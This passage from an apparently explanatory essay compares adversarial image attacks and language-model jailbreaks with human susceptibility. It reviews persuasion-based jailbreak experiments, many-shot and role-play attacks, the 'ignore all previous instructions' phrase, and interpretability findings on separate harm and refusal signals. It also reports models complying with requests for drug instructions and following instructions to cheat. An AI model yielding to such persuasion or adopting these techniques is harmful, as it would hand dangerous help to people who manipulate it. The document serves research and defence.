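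The three people labeled about 64% of these images correctly on average, which was 25% lower than their score on the clean versions. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, usually because the picture now seemed to show a different object. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

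About 28% of the network's apparent failures were therefore on pictures that no longer fit their labels. People could still recognize the other 72%, so the network's weakness is mostly real. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimated human score rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right.

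The human part of this study used only three raters, all from the team that built the network, so they are not a representative sample. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes even the clean ones hard to recognize. The attack also targeted the network, so the human score does not measure how people would do against an attack designed for them.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a similar limit by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting curves to the results. The curves predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, which is about the team's estimate of human performance. Reaching that accuracy with current methods would take around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, though one is a long extrapolation and the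 other is based on three people.

Their network is still the best by the strictest measure. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench ranked it first at 73.71%, compared with 46% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model at this budget. But MeanSparse's accuracy falls to 73.10% under a stronger attack, so the apparent gain disappears. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for the best of their four networks, at half the budget (4/255) and on a sample of 1,000 images.

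Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with the best undefended models on the same images and found that they were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of budget.

Conversely, a small distance doesn't guarantee that a picture still shows the same thing to a person, even if a network classifies it correctly. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 pictures until they looked like colored noise, while the network under attack still classified every one correctly with nearly full confidence. A second network, which stood in for human viewers, got only 48.5% right at an ℓ2 distance of 16. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network, but that is too few people to estimate its size. Adversarial training didn't prevent the effect.

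### The budgets at which the premise holds

The table shows the human results on one scale. For the ℓ2 experiment, the figure in brackets is the change per value if the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly.

| Budget | Result for people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Almost always miss the perturbation | Redgrave and Czajka |
| 2/255 | Choose the attack's target on 52% of trials, where chance is 50% | Veerabadran and colleagues |
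| 8/255 | Notice the perturbation over 80% of the time | Redgrave and Czajka |
| 8/255, robust network | Can't reliably read about 7% of a set of tiny test images | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 16/255 | Make relatively few errors when classifying a single image | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| ℓ2 of 30 (about 20/255), robust network | Give a different category about 90% of the time | Gaziv and colleagues |
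| 32/255, brief viewing | Make 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation | Veerabadran and colleagues |

"Imperceptible" is a fair description of perturbations at 1/255 but a poor one at 8/255. "Harmless to people" is a better description of perturbations from ordinary networks, which barely affect what people say they see at budgets up to 16/255, although they produce a measurable bias at 2/255. "Harmless" is inaccurate for perturbations from robust networks on some tiny pictures at 8/255 and on most photographs at an ℓ2 budget of 30.

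People therefore have an advantage that brain-derived defenses can try to copy, at least against the small perturbations that make ordinary networks fail. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the comparison favors people. An attacker can use a network's own gradients to tailor a perturbation to it, but every perturbation in these human experiments was designed for something other than the human visual system.

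## Would a jailbreak sway a person? Persuasion experiments

In the vision experiments, researchers could show people and networks the same pictures. Jailbreak researchers have mostly compared people and models less directly, by testing language models with techniques that psychologists have found to work on people.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a very large test of this kind in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tried the seven principles of persuasion for which the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, is known. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reason in writing before they answer, which might have helped them detect a trick.

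### Seven principles of persuasion, tried on models

Every conversation included a request for instructions for making one of six regulated substances, each from a different category on US government lists. The researchers kept only substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so the rates below don't show how often these models give out such instructions in general.

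For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000 (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500). The models complied in 35.3% of control conversations and 51.3% of persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | With persuasion | Rise in points |
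|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request, which the model grants first | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A family tie to the person asking | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | A statement that many others ask for the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | A sign that time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
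| Reciprocity | A favor that took more effort | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Each principle raised compliance on each of the three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Some increases were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request for one substance rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a sister instead of a stranger.

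Another language model scored the replies as refusals, partial answers that left out key details, or full answers. The headline rates count partial answers as compliance. According to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), human raters checked the scoring on 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the automated ones at about 0.73.

The evidence is narrower than the number of conversations makes it look, because the study had only one pair of prompts per principle. Running the same prompt 500 times measures its effect on one model very precisely but reveals little about other wordings. Meincke and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on wording and are not a ranking of the principles.

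The commitment result may also arise partly because the earlier exchange acts as an example, as in many-shot prompting. This is a simpler explanation than a tendency to stay consistent. In the commitment condition, the conversation already contains a question of the same kind and a full answer, while the control contains only the bare request. A better control would show the model a similar exchange between two other parties, so that it had an example to follow but no commitment of its own.

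### The earlier pilot and a test on open models

The same team's pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. The team asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, an increase of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 in the later study.

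The effects varied widely around these averages. When the drug request cited a famous AI developer instead of someone who knew nothing about AI, compliance rose from 4.7% to 95.2%. Praise had no effect on the same request because the control prompt already succeeded 99.9% of the time. When the tests included more insults and drugs, the average rise fell to about 28 percentage points. In a small follow-up with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion increased compliance in only about half the cases. In the rest, the model was already complying or refusing almost every time.

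The smaller effect in 2026 suggests that newer models resist persuasion better, but the team also changed the requests, the prompts and the scoring. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models sometimes recognized a persuasion tactic, and that compliance then fell sharply. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. The researchers therefore made some of the pressure less obvious, so the 16-point effect came from persuasion already adapted to these models.

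They also told Dolan that citing a survey of people made models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. In the pilot, however, telling GPT-4o mini that 92% of language models had agreed to insult the user, instead of 8%, raised compliance from 90% to 96%. The advantage of human examples may therefore not hold for every model or wording.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested six open models on 520 harmful requests. A language model without safety training rewrote each request once for each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. The jailbreak success rate rose on every model, for instance from 19% to 72% on Vicuna and from 0.8% to 29% on Phi-4.

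But the persuasive version got seven tries per request, since success with any of the seven rewrites counted, while the plain version got only one. If the tries are independent, seven plain tries on Vicuna could have succeeded at least once for up to 78% of the requests. The extra tries alone could therefore explain the rise on Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but not on Llama 2, Gemma 3 or Phi-4. On Phi-4, seven plain tries would have succeeded for at most about 5% of the requests. The most effective principle also varied by model. Authority worked best on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but worst on Llama 3.

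### The same levers on people

Psychologists call the human counterpart of the commitment condition the foot-in-the-door technique. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one. Commitment was the strongest principle in the 2026 experiment on models, but its effect on people is usually small.

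*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* notes that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. In its own repeats of the experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and overall compliance had dropped by 2013. A post on the site of Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, argues that the best-known of the 1966 results may not show the effect of agreeing to the small request at all, because it counts people regardless of whether they agreed.

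Reciprocity has held up better in replication. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so large that the person refuses, then makes the smaller, real request. The person tends to respond to this concession with one of their own, by agreeing. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, which records attempts to replicate Cialdini's 1975 study, lists one, from 2021, that found similarly high compliance.

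Most of these experiments tested requests for harmless favors. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are closer to a jailbreak because volunteers were under pressure to do something that seemed plainly wrong. An experimenter told them to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the original version, described in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

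The 65% result is the famous one, but in *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of 740 people went to the end. Obedience depended on eight features of the situation, including how legitimate and how far away the experimenter was, and how close the volunteer was to the victim. People were still obedient in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), where 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed every switch up to 150 volts, where the researchers stopped the experiment.

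A claim of authority can sway people even over the telephone. *Call Me A Jerk* cites a 1966 hospital experiment in which nurses followed improper orders from a caller who said he was a physician.

A reason can also sway people even when it adds no information. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* recounts an experiment in which someone asked to copy five pages before the person already at a photocopier. With no reason given, 60% agreed. Agreement rose to 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and to 93% when it was only "because I have to make copies". Letting someone copy five pages is a small favor, so this is weak evidence about requests that a person has a reason to refuse.

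Phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails, involve real deception. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts the usual failure rate in controlled tests at 9% to 20%. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a failure rate of 46.67% for emails that AI agents had personalized using information about the target. According to *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, security researchers have adapted Cialdini's principles to explain such scams, and they list authority, social proof and liking among the weaknesses that scammers exploit. These principles therefore do work on people outside the laboratory.

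### Why the percentages don't compare

The models' 51.3% and Milgram's 43.6% both depend on choices that the experimenters made, so comparing them doesn't show that models and people are about equally persuadable. Meincke and colleagues picked substances that gave middling control rates. Milgram's results varied with the arrangement of the room, and phishing results vary with the email.

The rates also measure different things. In Milgram's experiment, each person is one independent case, while the 500 conversations in each condition are repeated samples from one model. Compliance might mean giving a partial recipe, pressing a switch or clicking. The person in the laboratory believed that someone was being hurt and had to watch the experimenter's reaction, which has no equivalent in a chat. An attacker who fails with a model can usually start over in a new conversation, while a person remembers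 the first attempt and may warn others.

A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. *PAVE* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT models, playing volunteers in Milgram's experiment, kept giving shocks much as people had. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows why such a result is hard to interpret. It adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them.

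The three models that Bose tested almost never followed the group when the prompt didn't mention the experiment. When told that this was a replication of Asch, gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83% of the time, while the other two still almost never did. In replies where it conformed, gpt-oss-120B stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead. So a model can reproduce a well-known human weakness because the prompt mentions the experiment, even if it almost never shows that weakness otherwise.

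Meincke and colleagues didn't tell the models that they were in a persuasion study, and the models complied less when they spotted a tactic. Bose's explanation therefore doesn't account for the 16-point rise. It does undermine the broader inference that because models and people both yield to authority or to a majority, they do so for the same reason. The evidence supports only the claim that the same kinds of appeal can raise compliance in both. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned these patterns from human writing and from training that rewards agreeable answers, but they don't know the cause.

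### Giving people and models the same test

No published experiment appears to have given the same jailbreaks to people and models. The closest is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which used instructions to cheat. In that study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else who would report die rolls on their behalf. The same instructions then went to 975 other people and several language models. In a second task, these people and models had to declare income subject to a tax that went to charity.

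Across both tasks, people obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the models obeyed about 60% to 95%. The wording of the instructions didn't explain the difference, because the gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for models.

This is good evidence that the models were more willing to cheat on request. It doesn't show that they were easier to persuade, because the instructions were mostly plain requests and nobody had to be deceived. The researchers also hadn't started with requests that the models normally refused. Ending the prompt with a sentence that forbade false reports reduced the cheating considerably.

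Experiments on dark patterns (web designs that steer users toward choices they wouldn't otherwise make) do involve deception. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested 200 people and a set of AI agents on the same sites, and the designs steered people 31% to 33% of the time and agents more than 70% of the time. But in *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided the traps 67.5% of the time, and five agents did so 62% to 68% of the time. People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, but agents did much worse than people only in *DECEPTICON*. Whether models are easier to fool than people may therefore depend on which agents and tricks a researcher picks.

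An experiment could settle whether jailbreaks sway people by using a harmless secret instead of dangerous knowledge. Each participant, human or model, would work as a text-only assistant with the same written rules, one of which forbids revealing a code word except under stated conditions. Participants wouldn't need to know how to make a regulated substance, which most people don't. The experiment also wouldn't need a judge, as with the secret key that Schwinn and colleagues proposed.

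The participants would receive plain requests, matched controls and several types of jailbreak. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) disguises the same 100 harmful requests in nine ways, including authority, fiction, encoding and example exchanges, and a human study could adapt these disguises to the code word. Some senders would be honest and entitled to the secret, so refusing everyone would count as a failure. Afterward, the experimenters would ask the human participants whether they had believed the story, and whether the rules would have allowed the request if the story had been true.

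The most informative result would be whether the prompts that work best on people also work best on models. Average compliance could match by coincidence, but a match across individual prompts would be hard to explain unless people and models responded to similar things in the text. Running the experiment again with participants allowed to check claims with a supervisor would show how much of their resistance comes from their own judgment and how much from being able to ask someone else.

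### The case that people see through most jailbreaks

Many security researchers doubt that people would fall for these prompts. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (*IEEE Spectrum*, January 2026), Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore all previous instructions and hand over the cash. No worker would do it, but language models have obeyed such requests. Schneier and Raghavan call current models "far more gullible than people" and say that flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency work on models but wouldn't fool a child.

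They attribute the difference to context. A restaurant worker knows what customers normally ask for, remembers who has been trustworthy, and has procedures to follow. If something feels wrong, the worker can stop and ask the boss. A model has only the text, and its training pushes it to give an answer. Thacker makes a similar argument in *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs* and predicts that models able to read far more text at once would be much harder to jailbreak. Longer inputs might help in some cases, but they also made many-shot prompting practical.

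The prompts in the 2026 persuasion study partly support this view. Several of them, both persuasive and control, describe an imagined scene in which someone approaches the model. A human reader wouldn't be deceived into believing that a famous scientist from history had just walked up. The matched controls use the same kind of scene, so the scene alone can't explain the rise in compliance, and neither can a false belief of the sort that a con artist creates.

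Schneier and Raghavan also describe a case that counts against their position. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, said he was a police officer, and over long calls talked managers into strip-searching employees. The managers had the same context, training and physical surroundings that Schneier and Raghavan say protect workers in the drive-through example. Scams like this slowly build up a false situation, while the drive-through customer relies on a crude command. People seem much better than models at rejecting crude tricks, but that doesn't show how well they would resist a skilled one.

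### Stories that nobody can check

Suppose a chatbot user claims to be a nurse and asks how large a dose of a common medicine is dangerous. Answering is right if the claim is true, but might help someone cause harm if it's false. A careful person who had only this message couldn't tell whether the claim was true, so a wrong decision wouldn't show that the person was gullible.

Let *q* be the share of people sending this message who are lying. Let *b* be the benefit of answering an honest sender and *h* the harm of answering a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm on average if

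$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the harm is 50 times the benefit, answering is worthwhile only while fewer than 1 in 51 senders (about 2%) are lying. If the possible harm is a million times the benefit, even one liar in a million is enough to rule out an answer. This is why a plausible story may be a good reason to discuss medicine safety but not to explain how to build a weapon.

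A pharmacist or a bank clerk can reduce *q* by asking for identification or calling back on a known number. A model that receives only text can ask more questions, but a liar can answer those too. The share of liars also rises as people who want a forbidden answer learn that a story works and copy it. The nurse's words then become weaker evidence, even though real nurses still use them honestly.

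Most of the appeals in the persuasion experiments should have no bearing on whether a model or person complies. Being someone's sister, paying a compliment or having little time doesn't entitle anyone to instructions for making a regulated substance, even if the claims are true. Authority and social proof are less clear, since an expert might have a legitimate use for the information, and wide discussion of a subject is some evidence that it's safe to explain.

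The story of the grandmother's locket has elements of both. If it had been true, the code would have belonged to the family and reading it would have been harmless, so the user's claim mattered. The appeal to grief added emotional pressure but had no bearing on whether the letters were a CAPTCHA. A person might also have noticed that the letters looked like one, so they could have checked part of the claim against the picture.

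### How a person would probably respond to each type

The table applies this distinction to five types of jailbreak. The imagined target is a person who works as a text-only assistant, knows the rules and has the information the attacker wants.

| Type | Would a person notice something wrong? | Would a person comply? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Often not, if the role is plausible | Sometimes, even against the rules | People tend to obey someone they take to be legitimate, and text alone doesn't prove who is writing |
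| False justification | Often not, if the story is ordinary | Often, if the request would be proper were the story true | The person has reasoned correctly from a false statement; an irrelevant excuse should work less well |
| Fiction | Yes, the person knows it's a story | Probably with the story, less often with usable instructions inside it | Nobody is deceived, but the person may forget that real instructions still work outside the story |
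| Obfuscation | Yes, the text looks strange | Not until they decode it, and then about as often as with a plain request | The disguise contains no reason to say yes |
| Many-shot prompting | Yes, a long run of invented exchanges looks odd | Probably rarely | The examples aren't evidence that the final request is allowed |

Experiments and real scams support the first two rows. The other three are inferences, and the one for many-shot prompting is the least certain because people do copy one another. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that participants in Asch's experiments conformed on about 32% of the trials in which everyone else gave the wrong answer. But those participants sat in a room with people who appeared to be giving their honest opinions, and had to disagree with them aloud. Someone reading a hundred scripted dialogues faces no such group. A new employee might well follow the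 dialogues if they were presented as a record of how colleagues had handled earlier requests, but the attack would then be a false justification.

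## Why the model fails: evidence from inside networks

An attack's success rate doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. After the locket story, Bing Chat may have failed to recognize the letters as a CAPTCHA, or recognized them and read them out anyway, and the reply would look the same either way. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record the internal activity, change it, and see how the output changes. In image classifiers, they have mostly studied how a perturbation distorts the network's internal representation of an image. In language models, they have also studied whether a model that complies with a harmful request still represents it internally as harmful.

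### How tiny changes add up

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 color image by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the weights have an average size of 0.001, so no single value matters much. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker who moves every value in the more damaging direction shifts the total by

$$150{,}528\times 0.001\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 4.7$$

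Classifiers that choose between two labels commonly treat the total as the logarithm of the odds. In such a classifier, this shift changes the odds by a factor of about 110, which could lower its confidence in "panda" from 95% to about 14%. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture. The classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights, even when much stronger signals are present. They showed that a linear classifier, which lacks a deep network's complexity, has the same weakness. Their linear classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and an attack that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised that rate to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of plus and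 minus signs in the weights, and to a person it didn't look related to a 3 or a 7.

### Patterns that people don't use

The arithmetic doesn't explain why the weights match patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these patterns do help predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will learn any pattern that improves its predictions. Nothing in ordinary training favors ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" just as well.

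They called such clues non-robust features. In the case of two labels, let *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let *f* be a feature that turns an image *x* into a number. The feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

where *S* is again the set of perturbations within the budget. Suppose that a texture gives *f* = 1 on cats and −1 on dogs. If a perturbation within the budget can shift *f* by 3, an attacker can turn a cat's 1 into −2, and the texture now indicates a dog.

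Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a human. For example, they might slightly perturb a photograph of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, and it classified unaltered photographs well. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs with those labels.

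This is strong evidence that such features exist, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that they aren't the only cause of the weakness. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment, then looked for attacks that work differently. They trained several copies of the same network from different random starting points. If a perturbation made for one copy also changes the others' answers, it probably uses a pattern in the data that all the copies have learned. If it affects only the copy it was made for, it exploits an accident of that copy's weights, which the paper calls a bug.

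At small perturbation budgets, a sizable share of successful attacks were bugs, while at larger budgets most used shared features. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, attacks deliberately made not to work on the other copies kept their false label only 4% of the time, compared with about 95% for ordinary attacks. When they lost it, the network usually returned to the correct answer.

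Later work both extends and qualifies the finding that non-robust features are useful. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to medical images. But *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks classify some unaltered test photographs better than standard networks do, which suggests that non-robust features sometimes mislead a network even without an attacker. It also cites a 2023 objection that these features help only networks trained on labeled examples, and so are shortcuts for one way of learning rather than general facts about the images.

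Another explanation is that the patterns of activity for different concepts overlap inside a network, which researchers call superposition. They overlap because a network usually represents more concepts than it has numbers to represent them with. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, chooses among 1,000 labels using 512 numbers. Suppose that 50 unrelated features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 raises the gibbon score by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 without adding anything gibbon-like to the image.

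Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. Attacks found by gradient search pointed close to the predicted direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the cause in every vulnerable network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which reports experiments on toy models and ResNet-18, also calls it at least one cause.

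These explanations are compatible. Small changes add up, often by activating patterns that the network learned from real data, and the way the network packs its concepts together helps determine which changes work. In each case, the attack distorts how the network represents the picture. A classifier has no later step that could turn a correct representation into a wrong label, whereas a language model could represent a harmful request accurately and still answer it.

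### Conflicts and gaps in safety training

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, both of which lie in training. The first is "competing objectives," a conflict between the model's goals. The second is "mismatched generalization," which occurs when safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can handle.

To test the first idea, the researchers wrote prompts with harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply, which made a refusal awkward to write. These drew forbidden answers from GPT-4. When the researchers reversed the instructions so that they no longer discouraged a refusal, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to the test requests, so what the instructions said mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

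Wei and colleagues found that attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests they evaluated, including all 32 taken from the developers' own safety tests. They argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because the goals would still conflict and a model that could read more codes and languages would have more abilities that safety training might not cover.

These rates are out of date because the models tested were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The ideas have lasted longer, but the evidence for them came only from the models' inputs and outputs. A prompt designed around a conflict of goals can work for some other reason, and the experiments included no measurements inside the models to check for this.

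### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many-shot prompting has a more precise explanation. Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Anthropic measured how the probability of a harmful answer changed with the number of examples, *n*, and found that it followed a power law:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

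The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and falls to zero when it is certain. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and *K* is the level that remains no matter how many examples the attacker adds.

If, for example, *K* is 0 and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left side. A 1% probability of a harmful answer would rise to 10%, and then to about 32% after another quadrupling.

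Safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, made harmful answers less likely at the start, which means a larger *C* in the formula, but it didn't reduce α. With α at 0.5, doubling *C* forces the attacker to use four times as many examples to get the same result. That helps, but it only lengthens the prompt the attacker needs. Training the model specifically to resist many-shot attacks had the same limitation.

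Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, so the attack needed fewer. Anthropic's researchers also found two simple mechanisms that produce such power laws in a simplified mathematical model of a language model, but they didn't check whether real models use them. The attack works because the model follows the examples too closely, not because it misreads them. If the jailbreak does depend on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, a developer can't easily remove one without damaging the other.

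### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Researchers look for the decision itself by comparing a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. A language model computes a long list of numbers at every layer for each token it reads. Researchers average these lists over several hundred harmful requests and, separately, over several hundred harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a new prompt's activity can lie more or less far along it.

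*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal in a range of open chat models. Models stopped refusing harmful requests when researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when researchers added it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts lower activity along this direction. The 2024 paper did not settle whether the direction represents refusal or a related concept such as "harm" or "danger".

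Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harm and refusal have different directions in the model's activity, which are easiest to see at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, and at the last token before the answer, it grouped them by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted looked like other harmful requests at the first position and like other accepted requests at the second.

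They then changed each signal separately. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm. The right answer was "No", but strengthening the harm signal switched the model's answer to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal usually left the answer at "No", even though the same change made the model refuse when it was given the request alone. A model can therefore refuse a request without registering it as harmful, and it may also be able to register harm without refusing.

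Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in some jailbreaks, which reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. They used the internal harm signal of Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, to classify persuasion jailbreaks with 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. Qwen2 therefore already contained the information needed to recognize many of the attacks that worked on it.

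### What role-play changes inside a model

The most detailed study of role-play jailbreaks is by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B) on requests from two standard collections. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic and form. They presented both versions on their own and inside four role-play settings, each with a role, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The harmful request was always stated openly.

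Role-play cut refusals from between 41% and 99% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection, to at most about 10%. To find out what had changed, the researchers measured the average difference in activity between harmful and benign versions. Let *r* be this difference without role-play and *d* the difference with it. They compared the two using

$$\rho=\frac{\langle d,\,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

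which is about 1 if the original difference survives at full strength and about 0 if it has disappeared. They calculated it once over the words of the request and once over the tokens just before the answer begins.

Three of the models had enough successful and failed role-play requests to compare. Where role-play had overcome a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. Where the model still refused, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. So the difference between harmful and benign remained strong where the model read the request, but weakened before it began to answer.

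Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the activity directly to test whether the weakening causes the compliance, since a correlation like this can't show that. Adding back the missing difference just before the answer restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. Removing the difference from plain requests, without role-play, stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These figures probably overstate the effect, because they are the best results from many settings and the researchers tested on the same requests they had used to calculate the difference.

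In a stricter test on separate requests, the researchers left the prompt unchanged but shifted the model's internal activity toward its average for prompts without the scenario, or without the instructions for the answer. When the prompt assigned no role, undoing the scenario's effect reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, and undoing the instructions' effect reduced them by 11 to 35 points. The results were less consistent when the prompt assigned a role. In Llama, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of the text. Replacing these heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56 points, while doing the same to random groups of heads did not.

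Undoing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, which makes these results harder to interpret. At least in Gemma, the change seems mostly to have made the model refuse more often, rather than restoring its ability to tell which requests it should refuse. The study therefore shows that activity just before the answer influences refusal, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that normally carries a warning from the request to the answer.

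The strong signal at the request also needs careful interpretation. The harmful and benign versions contain different words, and role-play leaves those words unchanged, so some difference was bound to remain. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that the model has judged the request harmful in its new setting. Zhao and colleagues tested that judgment more directly with the question they asked their models. The evidence is also limited because the four models are small by current standards, automated judges or phrase filters labeled the answers, and most of the requests in the stricter test had already appeared in earlier stages of the project.

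Even so, both studies suggest that role-play usually works on these models without preventing them from detecting the harm. The failure is mostly in the decision to comply, not in perception, as it was when a network classified an image of a panda as a gibbon.

### Jailbreaks that do hide the harm

This conclusion doesn't extend to every jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful attack. In the rewriting attack, another language model reworded the request until Llama complied.

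| Attack | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

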